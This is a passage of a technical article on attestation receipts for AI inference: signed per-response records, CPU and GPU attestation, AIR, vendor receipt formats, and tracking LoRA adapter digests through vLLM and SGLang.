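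Tsyrulnikov's implementation enforces this rule only on Nitro. In February 2026 he tested it on Nitro, on a Google Cloud machine with TDX, and on another with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, and it produced well-formed receipts on all three. But on the Google machines, the receipt cites a quote made at boot, while a separate attestation binds the key, so under the draft's rule those receipts count only as signed logs. The Nitro machine had no GPU, so as of the July 2026 draft the implementation could not produce a fully bound receipt for a model running on a GPU.

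### What CPU evidence leaves out about the GPU

Even a fully bound AIR receipt would cover only the CPU side, because a TDX quote measures the confidential VM. The VM's registers don't record the GPU's own firmware, its own attestation key, or whether its confidential mode is on. AIR v1 therefore forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

The gap affects the model's identity as well as the user's privacy. The measured software may hash the correct weights in protected memory, but it then has to send them to the GPU. If confidential mode is off, the host can alter the weights in transit, and the receipt would still list the original digest.

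An operator can narrow the gap in software by having code inside the confidential VM check the GPU's evidence and refuse to load the model if the check fails. Slides from a Montreal meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describe a similar arrangement, in which code in the main TEE evaluates the evidence from other components and reports only the results. A client that recognizes the VM's code from its measurements can infer that the check took place, but it has to trust the code to check correctly and to have up-to-date reference values for the GPU.

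### Checking CPU and GPU together

The more common approach is composite attestation, in which a verifier outside the server appraises both kinds of evidence. Intel (2026) documents how its Trust Authority service does this with NVIDIA:

1. Intel's client software collects a quote from the confidential VM and a signed report from each GPU, and sends them to Trust Authority.
2. Trust Authority verifies the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
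3. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU measurements with its published reference values and returns a signed token.
4. Trust Authority checks NVIDIA's certificate, puts the GPU results inside its own token next to the TDX results, and signs the whole.

The GPU section of the token gives an overall pass or fail result. For each GPU, it also lists the model, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, and whether debug mode was off.

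If NVIDIA's service is down, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token. Intel also offers a local verifier, which doesn't call NVIDIA's attestation service but still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Either way, the user relies on NVIDIA for the GPU result.

To connect receipts to both the CPU and GPU results, the server can bind the receipt key in the TDX quote it submits. The token then covers the software that holds the key and the GPUs that the software uses. But an AIR v1 receipt can cite only the raw quote, so the client has to get the GPU result separately and make sure it belongs to the same quote.

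### Formats that could carry both sets of evidence

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, July 2026) defines a container that could replace this manual matching. The container, a proposed internet standard, can hold several pieces of evidence in different formats, each with its own label, so one collection could contain a TDX quote and eight GPU reports.

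The container adds no protection of its own. An operator with a compromised GPU could replace its report with one from a healthy GPU. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a cryptographic link between all the pieces that describe one machine. The link can be a signature over the collection, a hash of one piece inside another, or a shared nonce.

A shared nonce is probably the weakest of these for a GPU. It shows that two devices answered the same challenge, but an operator could pass the challenge to a healthy GPU in another machine. Hashing the GPU report into the CPU quote is better because the measured software then chooses which report to include. The optional last field of AIR's TDX construction could hold this hash, although the draft does not define this use.

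*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format for evidence from GPUs and other attached devices. In its example, an agent inside the confidential VM receives a nonce, sends it to the CPU platform and every device, collects their answers in a single container in this format, and signs it. The agent is measured software that communicates directly with its own devices, so its signature gives the verifier a reason to believe that the CPU platform and devices belong together.

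The format makes the device's signature over its measurements optional. Without that signature, the verifier must trust the agent to relay accurately what the GPU reported. A client that wants evidence rooted in NVIDIA's hardware should require the signature. The IETF's attestation working group had adopted Poirier and colleagues' draft by late September 2026. Tsyrulnikov names both the container and this format as candidates for a future version of AIR that covers GPUs.

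### Models spread over several GPUs or machines

A large model may use all the GPUs in a server, as in the eight-GPU launch command for Inkling. One Trust Authority request can cover up to eight GPUs, so a single token can cover such a server. The overall pass applies only to the GPUs in the request, so a client should compare the number of devices in the token with the number in the manifest's launch flags. If the flags split the model across eight GPUs and the token lists seven, one GPU is unaccounted for.

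A model that needs 16 GPUs may run on two servers, each with its own confidential VM and quote. AIR v1 allows one attestation document per receipt, so the receipt can cite only one of the two quotes. The server that signs receipts could verify the other server's CPU and GPU evidence, and only then send it any part of the model over a connection encrypted to a key in that evidence. The client would then have to trust that the signing server's measured code made this check. A later format could instead cite a collection of evidence from both servers. The client could then check everything itself, but would have to handle more data.

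### Where to put the artifact digest

After binding the key, the system's designer must still choose where to record the model's digest. Software, not hardware, hashes the weights in all of these arrangements, and where the digest is recorded determines when the user has to trust that software.

| Location | Does the hardware sign it? | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Report data | Yes, as data supplied by software | The code that fills the field each time it requests a quote |
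| Runtime register, such as RTMR3 on TDX | Yes, as a measurement | The loader that records the digest before using the files |
| Receipt alone | No | The code that holds the signing key, at every response |

AIR v1 puts the digest only in the receipt. Tsyrulnikov states that the `model_hash` field does not by itself prove that the server loaded the hashed files. Proving this still depends on what the measured code hashes.

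If the artifact digest is included in the report data, the hardware's signature also covers the digest. AIR's seven fields don't include an artifact digest, so a designer would have to add a field for it and choose a new domain label. The server also needs a new quote whenever the digest changes.

A runtime register has an advantage over both, because software can add to it but cannot overwrite it. When the loader records a digest d, the processor computes

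new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ d).

Suppose a server's loader records the digest of a cheap model, and an intruder later takes over the inference engine. The intruder can request a new quote with an expensive model's digest in the report data, or sign receipts that list it, but cannot remove the cheap model's digest from the register. To interpret the register, the verifier needs the list of recorded digests, from which it recomputes the register's value from the start.

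The register does not protect against the opposite change. If the loader correctly records the expensive model and the intruder later loads a cheap one without recording it, the register still matches the expensive model. Tinfoil fixes the weights' root hash in the measured boot configuration, which offers some protection because the kernel rejects changed blocks as the engine reads them. This protection depends on the kernel staying intact, and it does not cover weights that an intruder brings in over the network.

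AIR also makes RTMR3 optional in a receipt. A client that relies on a digest in RTMR3 has to reject receipts that omit it, and has to compare the receipt's copy with the value in the signed quote.

For a server with one base model and many adapters, it makes sense to record the digests in more than one place. The base model rarely changes, so its digest can go in the boot configuration or a runtime register. The adapter's digest stays in the receipt, because requesting a new quote every time the adapter changes would be slow.

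## Writing a signed receipt for each response

Attestation evidence usually describes a server at startup, but the prompt, the answer and often the adapter change with every request. The receipt therefore has to record all three in a form that nobody can later attach to a different answer.

### What a receipt has to contain

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Artifact digest | The answer could have come from any model or adapter on the server |
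| Request hash | An operator could present the receipt as the record of a different prompt |
| Response hash | An operator could attach the receipt to another model's answer |
| Reference to the attestation evidence | A client could check the signing key against one machine and the measurements against another |
| Nonce | A gateway could return a stored answer and receipt when the same question comes up again |
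| Time | A client could not tell how old the record is |
| Unique identifier | Someone could submit one receipt twice as evidence of two answers |

A receipt contains hashes of the prompt and answer, not their text. This keeps the receipt small and lets a hospital, for example, give its receipts to an auditor without revealing the conversations. The hospital still has to keep exact copies of its requests and responses, because without them it can't show which exchange a receipt belongs to.

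### How AIR encodes a receipt

AIR receipts are encoded in CBOR, a binary counterpart of JSON. Each receipt is a COSE_Sign1 structure, the standard envelope for CBOR data with a single signature. It contains a protected header that specifies the signature algorithm, an unprotected header, the claims, and a 64-byte signature. The signature covers the protected header and the claims. Tsyrulnikov requires the unprotected header to be empty because anyone could alter it without invalidating the signature.

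The claims are the receipt's labelled values. AIR has 16 required claims and two optional ones, `eat_nonce` and `model_hash_scheme`. This table groups them by how a client can confirm them, following Tsyrulnikov's classification:

| How a client can confirm the value | Claims |
|---|---|
| Compare it with something the client already has | `model_hash`, `request_hash`, `response_hash`, `eat_nonce` |
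| Check it against the platform's attestation document | `attestation_doc_hash`, `enclave_measurements` |
| No outside evidence; the signing software asserts it | `iss` (issuer), `iat` (time), `cti` (unique identifier), `eat_profile` (format version), `model_id`, `model_version`, `model_hash_scheme`, `policy_version`, `sequence_number`, `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb`, `security_mode` |

Twelve of the 18 claims are in the last row. The signature shows that the software wrote them, but a faulty or dishonest server can sign a false value. For example, the time comes from the server's clock, and a Nitro enclave takes its clock from the host. The `security_mode` claim is useful only for rejecting receipts, because a dishonest server would write `production`. An honest test server writes `evaluation`, and clients that make production decisions must refuse its receipts.

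The set of claims is closed, so a client must reject a receipt containing any claim it doesn't recognise. This prevents an attacker from adding a harmless-looking claim that one client ignores and another acts on. It also means that AIR v1 receipts can't include a separate adapter digest or the sampling temperature, and adding either would require a new version of the format.

A typical receipt is under 1 KB, and clients reject any receipt over 65,536 bytes. Receipts stay small because they contain the hash of the attestation document rather than the document itself, which the client has to obtain separately.

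AIR is one company's proposal, not a standard. Tsyrulnikov works at Cyntrisec but submitted the draft as an individual. The draft seeks only informational status, and its current version expires on 6 January 2027. Cyntrisec wrote both of the implementations it lists, so the draft offers no evidence yet that an outside team can produce compatible receipts from the text alone. It comes with 19 test receipts, 17 of them deliberately invalid, that such a team could use. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a second Internet-Draft that appeared in August, defines a compact receipt that anyone with the issuer's public key can check offline.

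### What TME and KNOX sign

Two research designs express the same idea as formulas. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* calls its design TME and its per-response record a proof of inference. TME builds the record from three signed statements:

σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_in = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here H is a hash function, π is the system prompt, and Sign uses a key held inside the TEE. The weights include the base model and its adapter. The third statement, the proof of inference, contains the first two.

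TME hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses σ_M for every answer. Hashing gigabytes of weights again for every answer would be impractical.

In TME, a second model checks the main model's output for private information and, if it finds any, rewrites the answer before the user receives it. TME signs the check and the rewrite separately, and each signed statement includes σ_inf. Any service that filters or edits answers needs something similar, because a hash of the main model's output won't match the edited text.

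Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a sandbox in which regulators can monitor AI agents without seeing the weights. For each call to a model, KNOX signs

Sign('InfAtt', H(w, x, y), GPU evidence),

where w is the weights, x is the prompt and its context, and y is the output. The label `InfAtt` marks the statement as an inference record. As written, the formula hashes all the weights on every call. But KNOX computes the weights' digest once per run, so the hash for each call presumably uses that digest in place of w.

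Unlike an AIR receipt, this record includes GPU evidence. Neither formula has a separate place for an adapter.

### What services sign today

The records that companies currently attach to responses contain less about the model than these designs do.

Phala's *Receipt* documents the most detailed format. Phala runs a gateway inside a TEE, and the gateway signs a log of what happened to each request. The log can include hashes of the request as received and as forwarded, so a client can detect that the gateway changed the prompt, but not how. The receipt's `model` field holds the model name the client requested. The gateway also records whether it verified the server that ran the model.

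An older Phala format, which Phala's *Signature* describes as a legacy wrapper, signs only the request hash and response hash, joined by a colon, so the signature does not cover the time or the model's name. The reseller NanoGPT returns the same set of fields, including a full receipt, according to its *TEE Signature*.

The GPU cloud company io.net puts its signature in the response's HTTP headers. Another header gives the digest of the container image, the package of software running in the TEE. io.net's *Verification Guide* says the signed text is "typically" the response body and leaves the exact format to the implementation. The guide's complete sample client verifies the signature but never compares the signed text with the answer. A developer who copied this client would accept an altered answer if it came with a valid signature.

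Cohere's per-response certificate is an attestation token. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers who use its Python wrapper receive the token in a header with every response. Intel Trust Authority issues the token on Intel machines. On AMD machines, the customer's own proxy signs it with a key that exists only while the proxy is running, and Cohere describes the token as a record of the proxy's own check. A customer therefore can't use the AMD token to convince a regulator who doesn't already trust them. The token fields that Cohere documents don't include a request or response hash, so the token doesn't show which response it accompanied. The encrypted connection assures the customer of that link at the time, but it leaves no signed record of the exchange.

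Two other services sign the exchange itself. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* describes a signature, made inside the TEE, over hashes of the request and response. In EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, clients rebuild a text message by joining a blockchain ID, the model's name, the prompt and the output.

The table shows what each format covers, according to the companies' documentation as of December 2026:

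| Service | Identifies the weights? | Identifies the adapter? | Covers the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | No, only the requested model name | No | Yes, by hash |
| io.net | No, only the container image | No | Not specified |
| Cohere | No, only the policy, hardware and software | No | No |
| OpenGradient | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, by hash |
| EigenCloud | No, only a model name | No | Yes, as text |

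None of the five describes including a digest of the weights or adapter in its per-response record. But Tinfoil attests a digest of the weights, and Phala signs hashes of the request and response. A service could combine the two by signing Phala-style receipts with a key bound to Tinfoil-style evidence.

### Matching the exact bytes

A client can confirm a hash only if it hashes exactly the same bytes as the server. In JSON, `{"temperature":0}` and `{"temperature": 0}` mean the same thing, but the extra space gives the second a different hash.

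Checking a Phala receipt requires the exact bytes sent and received. Most applications never handle those bytes, because a library builds the request and parses the response for them. Phala's TypeScript SDK therefore computes both hashes as the data passes through. An application that stores only the parsed answer can't check the receipt later.

The other approach is to hash normalized text. OpenGradient's checker accepts either the plain text of the answer or the full JSON response, from which it extracts the text. The check works even if a proxy has reformatted the JSON. But a hash of the text alone doesn't cover the rest of the response, such as the reason the model stopped or the token count that determines the bill. The client and server also have to extract the text the same way.

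EigenCloud's message has a different weakness. Its example joins the blockchain ID and the model's name with no separator. If EigenCloud joins the prompt and output the same way, someone could move a sentence from the end of the prompt to the start of the output without changing the signed message.

AIR lets each service decide which bytes count as the request and response, so two services could both follow the draft and produce different hashes for the same exchange. Tsyrulnikov notes that these bytes may differ from what the model processed, since the server first applies a chat template and a tokenizer. An operator needs to publish its rule for choosing the bytes. A client that knows the rule can then use the template and tokenizer from the manifest to reconstruct the model's input.

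### Streamed answers

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Phala's response hash covers the whole stream in order, including the formatting around each piece. The server can't finish this hash until the stream ends, so Phala's *Receipts and sessions* tells clients to fetch the receipt afterward. The receipt's identifier can arrive earlier, in the response headers.

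A signature over the whole answer can't go in those headers, because a streaming server sends them before it has generated the full answer. In io.net's guide, the code that compares the signed text with the answer handles only non-streaming responses.

Users of a streamed service therefore read most of the answer before they can verify any of it. This matters little for conversation, but software that acts on the answer, for example by placing an order, should wait for the receipt.

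### Cancelled answers

If a user stops an answer halfway, the server may already have generated more text than the user received. In that case, a hash of the full answer won't match the text the user has. AIR has no claim that marks an answer as partial, so a client can't distinguish a cancelled answer from one that somebody cut short in transit.

KNOX similarly lets a regulator tell an interrupted agent run from one with missing steps. When a time limit, a resource limit or an outside signal stops a run, the software signs a record of the cause, the run's state and the step the agent was about to take. If the whole process crashes, however, KNOX loses the run and any unfinished records.

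An inference server could adapt this by signing a hash of the bytes it sent and the reason it stopped. The last few bytes might still not reach the user, so the server would also need to sign intermediate hashes during the stream. The user could then check the partial response against the latest signed hash that matches it. SHA-256 processes data in order, so the server can produce intermediate hashes without rehashing the earlier bytes each time.

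### Tool calls

When a model uses a tool, such as a database search, it usually returns a request for the search. The application runs the search and sends the result back to the model for another inference. One question from the user can therefore produce several receipts. Each AIR v1 receipt covers one inference and has no field linking it to the others, though Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version could include the previous receipt's hash.

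Until then, the application can keep all the receipts and check that each new request contains the previous answer. The request hash also covers the search result, but it doesn't show that the result came from the database. Phala's receipts likewise don't cover agent tools.

When the service runs the search itself, the retrieved text affects the answer but is not in the client's request and may not be in the response, so the client may not see it. Tsyrulnikov also suggests that a future version include separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt, the retrieved text and a log of tool calls.

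KNOX links an agent's steps in a hash chain:

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i),

where m_i is the hash of step i's record and seq_i is its position. Removing, reordering or changing a step changes the final value, and one hardware quote covers that value for the whole run. Duddu and colleagues also hash each tool's output. This shows what the agent read, but not whether it was true.

### Hashes of short prompts

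Short user prompts are as easy to guess from a hash as short system prompts. If a clinic's software always sends the same question with one of 2,000 drug names filled in, anyone who knows the wording and has the receipt can hash all 2,000 versions and find the match almost instantly. A yes-or-no answer is even easier to guess from its hash.

Hashes of private values can reveal the original text if it is predictable enough to guess, although the appendix to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that they reveal nothing about it. The remedy is to hash the text with a secret value, called a salt. Tsyrulnikov suggests using the nonce or a random value as the salt. The nonce is a poor choice because an AIR receipt contains it, so anyone with the receipt can read it. A random value kept out of the receipt gives better protection.

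A salt makes checking harder because an auditor needs both the request and the salt to recompute the hash. AIR v1 has no field for the salt, so the service would have to deliver it separately, perhaps inside the encrypted response.

Even with a salt, receipts reveal some information about use. Receipts signed with the same key come from the same server, and anyone who has two of them can estimate from their sequence numbers how many requests the server handled in between. Tsyrulnikov allows a server to write a constant sequence number to hide this count.

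### A receipt for one base model and one adapter

Suppose the company with the legal and medical adapters wants to issue AIR receipts. AIR's format is closed, so the company can't add a field for the adapter's digest. Making a separate manifest for each combination is better than writing the digest into `model_version`, which accepts any text, because ordinary AIR clients wouldn't check for it there. The manifest for the medical model leaves out the two lines about the legal adapter, and its digest is, say, `8c3f`.

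A hospital's software asks the medical model about a drug dose and sends a nonce with the question. The server returns an answer and this receipt, with invented values and shortened digests:

```
iss                   "models.example"
iat                   1796115600   (09:00 UTC, 1 December 2026)
cti                   5e0c
eat_profile           the fixed AIR v1 identifier
eat_nonce             b7d2
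model_id              "acme-medical"
model_version         "2026-11"
model_hash            8c3f
model_hash_scheme     "sha256-manifest"
request_hash          19ae
response_hash         d604
attestation_doc_hash  72fb
enclave_measurements  MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3
policy_version        "policy-2026.11"
sequence_number       4182
execution_time_ms     2310
memory_peak_mb        61440
security_mode         "production"
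```

With full-length digests and a 32-byte nonce, this receipt takes up about 770 bytes, including the signature. Ten million receipts would take up less than 8 GB, so storage is unlikely to be an obstacle.

The hospital hashes the published manifest and gets `8c3f`, which identifies the base model, the medical adapter, the default settings and the other files listed. Its request hashes to `19ae` and the answer to `d604`. The nonce matches the one it sent. The hospital still has to verify the signature and check that the quote with hash `72fb` binds the signing key to approved software.

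If a bug makes the engine apply the legal adapter to this request while the receipt code records the medical one, every check still passes. The hashes record what the measured software reported, so they don't prove that the answer came from the recorded weights. Tsyrulnikov says explicitly that the request and response hashes don't prove that the response is the model's output for that input.

The two research designs make stronger claims. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* says that its proof of inference certifies that the committed model produced the output, and Duddu and colleagues say much the same of KNOX. But the signatures in both designs also cover only hashes that the measured software supplies. The claims hold if that software runs the model it hashed and signs the resulting output. Verifying this requires examining the code, especially the part that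 connects the adapter the engine applies to the digest in the receipt.

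## Recording which adapter and settings each request actually used

The code that fills in a receipt runs alongside an inference engine, and current engines identify adapters by name. Neither vLLM nor SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, documents a digest field in the request that loads an adapter. To make the receipt identify the adapter that produced the answer, an operator has to trace the name through the engine and find every point where it can come to refer to a different adapter.

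### How one server runs many adapters

An operator can start vLLM with a base model and a list of adapters, each given as a name and a file location. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a client selects an adapter by putting its name in the request's `model` field, as if it were a separate model. In SGLang, according to *LoRA Serving*, the client can either write the base model's name and the adapter's name with a colon between them, or send a list with one adapter name per input, where `None` selects the base model.

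Both engines process requests for different adapters together, because a GPU is more efficient when it works on many sequences at once. If x_j is the input to a layer for sequence j, and a is the adapter chosen for that sequence, the layer computes

y_j = W x_j + s_a B_a A_a x_j.

The engine can compute W x_j for the whole batch and then add each sequence's adapter term. A sequence for the base model has no adapter term. The adapter a customer gets therefore depends on one index per sequence, and a wrong index gives that customer someone else's adapter.

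GPU memory has room for only a few adapters at a time. SGLang allows eight per batch by default and evicts the least recently used one when it needs space, although an operator can pin an adapter to prevent this. vLLM also keeps adapters in a least-recently-used cache and looks them up by integer ID.

Operators can add adapters to a running server either by calling a loading endpoint or by installing a resolver, a plugin that searches for an adapter's files when a request names one that isn't loaded. vLLM includes resolvers for a local directory and for Hugging Face. Its documentation warns against runtime loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

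### One request, stage by stage

Suppose the hospital sends its question to `acme-medical`. The request passes through six stages:

| Stage | What identifies the model or adapter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A router chooses a server | `model` field | The chosen server runs a smaller model |
| The API server looks up the name | Name, then integer ID and file path | The name now leads to different files |
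| The engine loads the weights | File path | The files have changed since the last load |
| The scheduler looks for cached work | Integer ID | Another version of the adapter produced that work |
| The GPU code applies the adapter | Slot in GPU memory | The slot holds different weights |
| The API server writes the response | Name | The name is the same in every case above |

The last row follows from vLLM's source code. The function that supplies the model name for a response returns only the adapter's name, or the base model's name if there is no adapter.

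### Names that change their meaning

SGLang's guide loads a rank-4 adapter as `lora0`, unloads it, and then reuses the name for a rank-256 adapter that writes database queries. It sends the same request before and after the change, and a different model answers each time.

vLLM can also replace an adapter in place. The new weights keep the old name and the old integer ID. The feature is meant for reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps updating an adapter "without interrupting ongoing inference", so an answer can begin with one version of the weights and end with another.

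A shorter mismatch occurs because vLLM's server loads the new weights into the engine before it updates its table of names. Between the two steps, the table still lists the old file path, so receipt code that read the table would sign the old version's digest.

When vLLM cannot load an adapter it has found, it logs a warning and tries the next resolver, which may have a different version under the same name. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* says the local-directory resolver validates the adapter's configuration file and checks that it matches the base model, but mentions no hash check. If the engine evicts an adapter from protected memory, it has to read the adapter's files again to use it again, and a malicious host may have changed them.

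Some adapters have no file. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.vllm_omni.utils*, part of a reinforcement-learning library, defines an adapter request that contains the weights themselves as arrays in memory. A server that accepts such requests has to hash the arrays directly. The hash should also cover each array's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes could describe different matrices.

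### When the adapter is missing or incomplete

vLLM returns an error if a request names an adapter that no resolver can find, and a different error if it finds the adapter but every attempt to load it fails. This is the right behaviour for a service that issues receipts, since a user who asked for a medical adapter should not get the bare base model without notice.

Some configurations leave out an adapter that was requested or set as a default. Modular's *LoRA adapters* explains that Modular's server starts with adapters disabled and ignores any adapter specified in a request while they are disabled. In vLLM, an operator can set one default adapter for prompts with audio and another for prompts with images. Because vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, it applies neither default when a prompt contains both audio and an image.

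A vLLM launch flag can also restrict adapters to certain layers. This changes the model but not the adapter's hash, so the manifest should record the flag with the other launch settings. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, vLLM can accept adapters in two file layouts. The operator declares the layout when loading each adapter, and vLLM does not check the declaration. A wrong declaration puts the weights in the wrong places and "silently produce[s] garbage outputs". The adapter's digest should cover the declaration because it is specific to each adapter.

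Routers need a different check because they choose a server before any engine receives the request. Suppose a router sends a request for a large model to a smaller one. If the engine signs the receipt, the receipt will contain the smaller model's digest, and the client can reject the answer. If the router signs instead, it first has to verify the server behind it. A router that changes the `model` field also changes the request, so the engine's request hash will not match the client's.

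Some services split one request between two machines, one that reads the prompt (prefill) and one that generates the answer (decode). NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, written for its Dynamo serving software, tells operators who split vLLM this way to load the adapter on both. The two machines can load different versions under the same name, so the machine that signs the receipt also needs the digest of the other machine's adapter.

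### Cached work from a different adapter

A model computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token, and uses them to process every later token. Engines store these results in a KV cache. With prefix caching, a new request that begins with the same text as an earlier one can reuse the stored results. This is safe only if the new request's weights would produce the same results, and most adapters change the keys and values.

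vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the engine finds reusable results. It divides the text into blocks and gives each block a hash, computed from the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block, and extra values such as the adapter's ID. Two adapters with different IDs therefore never share a block. But an in-place reload keeps the ID, so unless the engine also clears the old blocks, the new version will build on results from the old one. Dynamo's code reference on docs.rs describes a cache key that includes the adapter's name, which has the same weakness. Modular avoids the problem by requiring operators to turn off prefix caching if they want to use adapters.

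Correct keys do not protect against bugs in the cache itself. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and SGLang with GRIEF, a tool that generates many overlapping, valid requests and looks for failures. They found seven bugs, five in vLLM and two in SGLang, that corrupted shared state or broke isolation between requests. The developers confirmed all seven.

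An experiment on one of these cache bugs tested Qwen3-8B on maths problems under three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. Some answers changed only in the third condition. The wrong answers were fluent, and the server reported no error. A receipt for such an answer would list the right weights, adapter and prompt, even though those three together would not have produced it.

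GRIEF also found a bug in SGLang's handling of adapters. Under a particular mix of requests, the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters SGLang had loaded. An internal check caught the mismatch and stopped the server, but only after a delay in which the logs looked mostly normal. Zhao and colleagues report no wrong answers from this bug, but it is still a good reason not to copy a receipt's adapter digest from the scheduler.

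Sharing a cache between adapters is sometimes correct. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) modifies vLLM to support adapters that take effect only after a set sequence of tokens appears in the prompt. The base model alone processes everything before that sequence, so all such adapters can share those results. In the paper's tests, short answers finished up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. Forbidding adapters from ever sharing a block would give up that gain for no benefit.

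### Carrying the digest from lookup to receipt

An operator can close most of these gaps by replacing names with digests as early as possible:

1. When a request arrives, the measured code looks up the adapter's name once and attaches the digest to the request. Later stages ignore the name. If the lookup fails, the server returns an error.
2. Whenever the engine loads an adapter, including after an eviction, it hashes the copy in protected memory and refuses to continue if the result differs from the digest.
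3. The engine labels the GPU slot with the digest. It never overwrites a slot that a running request is using, so a new version goes into a new slot.
4. The prefix cache uses digests in its keys.
5. At each generation step, the engine reads the label of the slot that it passes to the GPU code for this sequence, and adds it to a short list for the request.
6. At the end, the list should contain one digest, equal to the one from step 1. If it does, the receipt code signs that value. Otherwise the server withholds the receipt and reports an error.

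Steps 5 and 6 matter most because the receipt code would sign what the client requested, even when the engine had done something else, if it copied the digest from step 1. These steps greatly reduce the code an auditor has to trust, though a bug in the GPU code could still read the wrong slot.

For step 4, the cache key for block i can be

k_i = H(k_{i−1}, tokens_i, d_base, d_adapter),

where d_base and d_adapter are the digests of the weights that computed the block. For a block that the base model computed alone, d_adapter is empty. This keeps two versions of an adapter apart after a reload and still allows the sharing that Li and colleagues introduced.

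vLLM users can get most of this without changing the cache code. vLLM accepts an optional salt with each request and mixes it into the hash of the first block, and every later block inherits it. The server could set this salt to a hash of the adapter's digest and any salt from the client. The cost is that Activated LoRA adapters could no longer share blocks with the base model. The hash function also matters. vLLM uses SHA-256 by default but offers a faster, non-cryptographic option, with which an attacker might be able to construct two prompts that have the same key.

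In the hospital's case, the name `acme-medical` points to the medical adapter's digest and to the manifest `8c3f` for that combination. If the company releases a new medical adapter at noon, the name points to a new digest and manifest from then on. A question that arrived at 11:59 keeps the old digest until its answer is complete.

### Updates that land in the middle of an answer

When an adapter is updated, the simplest policy is to let requests already running finish on the old version. The server keeps both versions loaded until the last of those requests ends, then frees the old version's slot. This takes up an extra slot for a few seconds or minutes, which a busy operator may notice on a server with eight slots.

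Few servers have room for two copies of the base weights, so to replace them the operator has to stop admitting requests, let the current ones finish, load the new weights, clear the prefix cache and resume admitting requests. A service with several servers can do this one server at a time, but clients will see two digests for the same model name until the last one is updated. The operator should announce both digests in advance.

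A reinforcement-learning system may switch to new weights partway through an answer instead of waiting for it to finish. It can then record each version it used and the token where that version took over, for example version `e45b` for tokens 1 to 310 and `b6f0` from token 311. AIR v1 can hold only one `model_hash`, so it cannot record this. From token 311 on, the new weights also use keys and values that the old weights computed, so neither version alone would have produced the rest of the answer. To reproduce the answer, an auditor would have to switch versions at the same token. For a medical or legal service, it is better to cancel the answer and start again than to issue such a receipt.

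### Which settings to sign

The request hash covers the settings that a client sent, but most clients send only a few and leave the rest to the server. vLLM already works out the full set. A log line in the vLLM forum discussion *Minimum requirements for Disaggregated Prefilling* lists 23 sampling settings for the prompt "San Francisco is the", with the temperature set to 0, output limited to one token and no seed. It also shows that the engine applied no adapter and lists the five token IDs that the model received. Receipt code could sign this information where the engine produces it.

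| Setting | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, penalties and length limits | Sign the values in force, including defaults |
| Seed | Sign the value, or state that there was none |
| Token numbers sent to the model | Sign a hash, with a secret salt if they include private text |
| System prompt | Sign the text or its hash if public; otherwise sign a salted commitment |
| Reasoning budget | Sign the value if customers pay for it; otherwise a salted commitment may be enough |

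A seed controls the random choices an engine makes when the temperature is above 0. An auditor trying to reproduce an answer will need the seed, but signing it does not guarantee a match, because of the rounding differences between machines described earlier.

Some of these values, such as a system prompt or a rule for setting reasoning budgets, may be trade secrets. A provider can keep them private by signing a salted commitment (the salted hash described earlier, c = H(salt ‖ value)) instead of the value itself. If a dispute arises, the provider can reveal the salt and the value to an auditor, and it cannot find a different value that gives the same c.

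If the provider uses a new salt for each receipt, users cannot tell whether two answers had the same system prompt. If it keeps one salt for as long as the prompt stays the same, c stays the same too, so users can see when the prompt changed without learning what it says. Keeping the salt seems better for customers who have tested a service and want to know when to test it again.

Keeping the reasoning budget secret is harder to justify. In the audit of shadow APIs, a cut in that budget was the suspected cause of the sharp fall in medical accuracy. A commitment that the user cannot open would not have exposed such a cut. The measured code could instead sign a minimum, such as "at least 8,000 tokens", and keep the exact figure private.

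When a system prompt defines the whole task, the people relying on the answer need to see it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes an application in which several parties submit private lists and the system prompt specifies what the model should find in common among them. Anyone who could change that prompt could make the model compute something else from the same lists.

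AIR v1's closed format has no fields for these settings, but a service can put them in the body of its response. If the service hashes the full response, the signature also covers them.

### Checking the weights again during generation

The design above hashes weights when they load and then relies on GPU memory to keep them intact. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps checking while the model runs, but for a different purpose. It lets a device maker ensure that a phone or similar device runs only the model the maker installed. The model runs outside the TEE, and the TEE inspects samples of it.

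The device maker slightly adjusts each layer's weights to embed a watermark. When a marked layer runs on certain secret inputs, the TEE can extract a known string of bits from its outputs. Every 100 generated tokens, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs them on the secret inputs and checks for the expected bits. If any bit is wrong, the system stops the model.

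These checks added an average of 9.3% to the time per token for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models, measured across six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory. Running the whole model inside the TEE on the same device added 473% and 626%, respectively.

Random checks can miss a change. If a model has M layers, an attacker alters t of them, and each round examines k, the chance that the attacker escapes r rounds is

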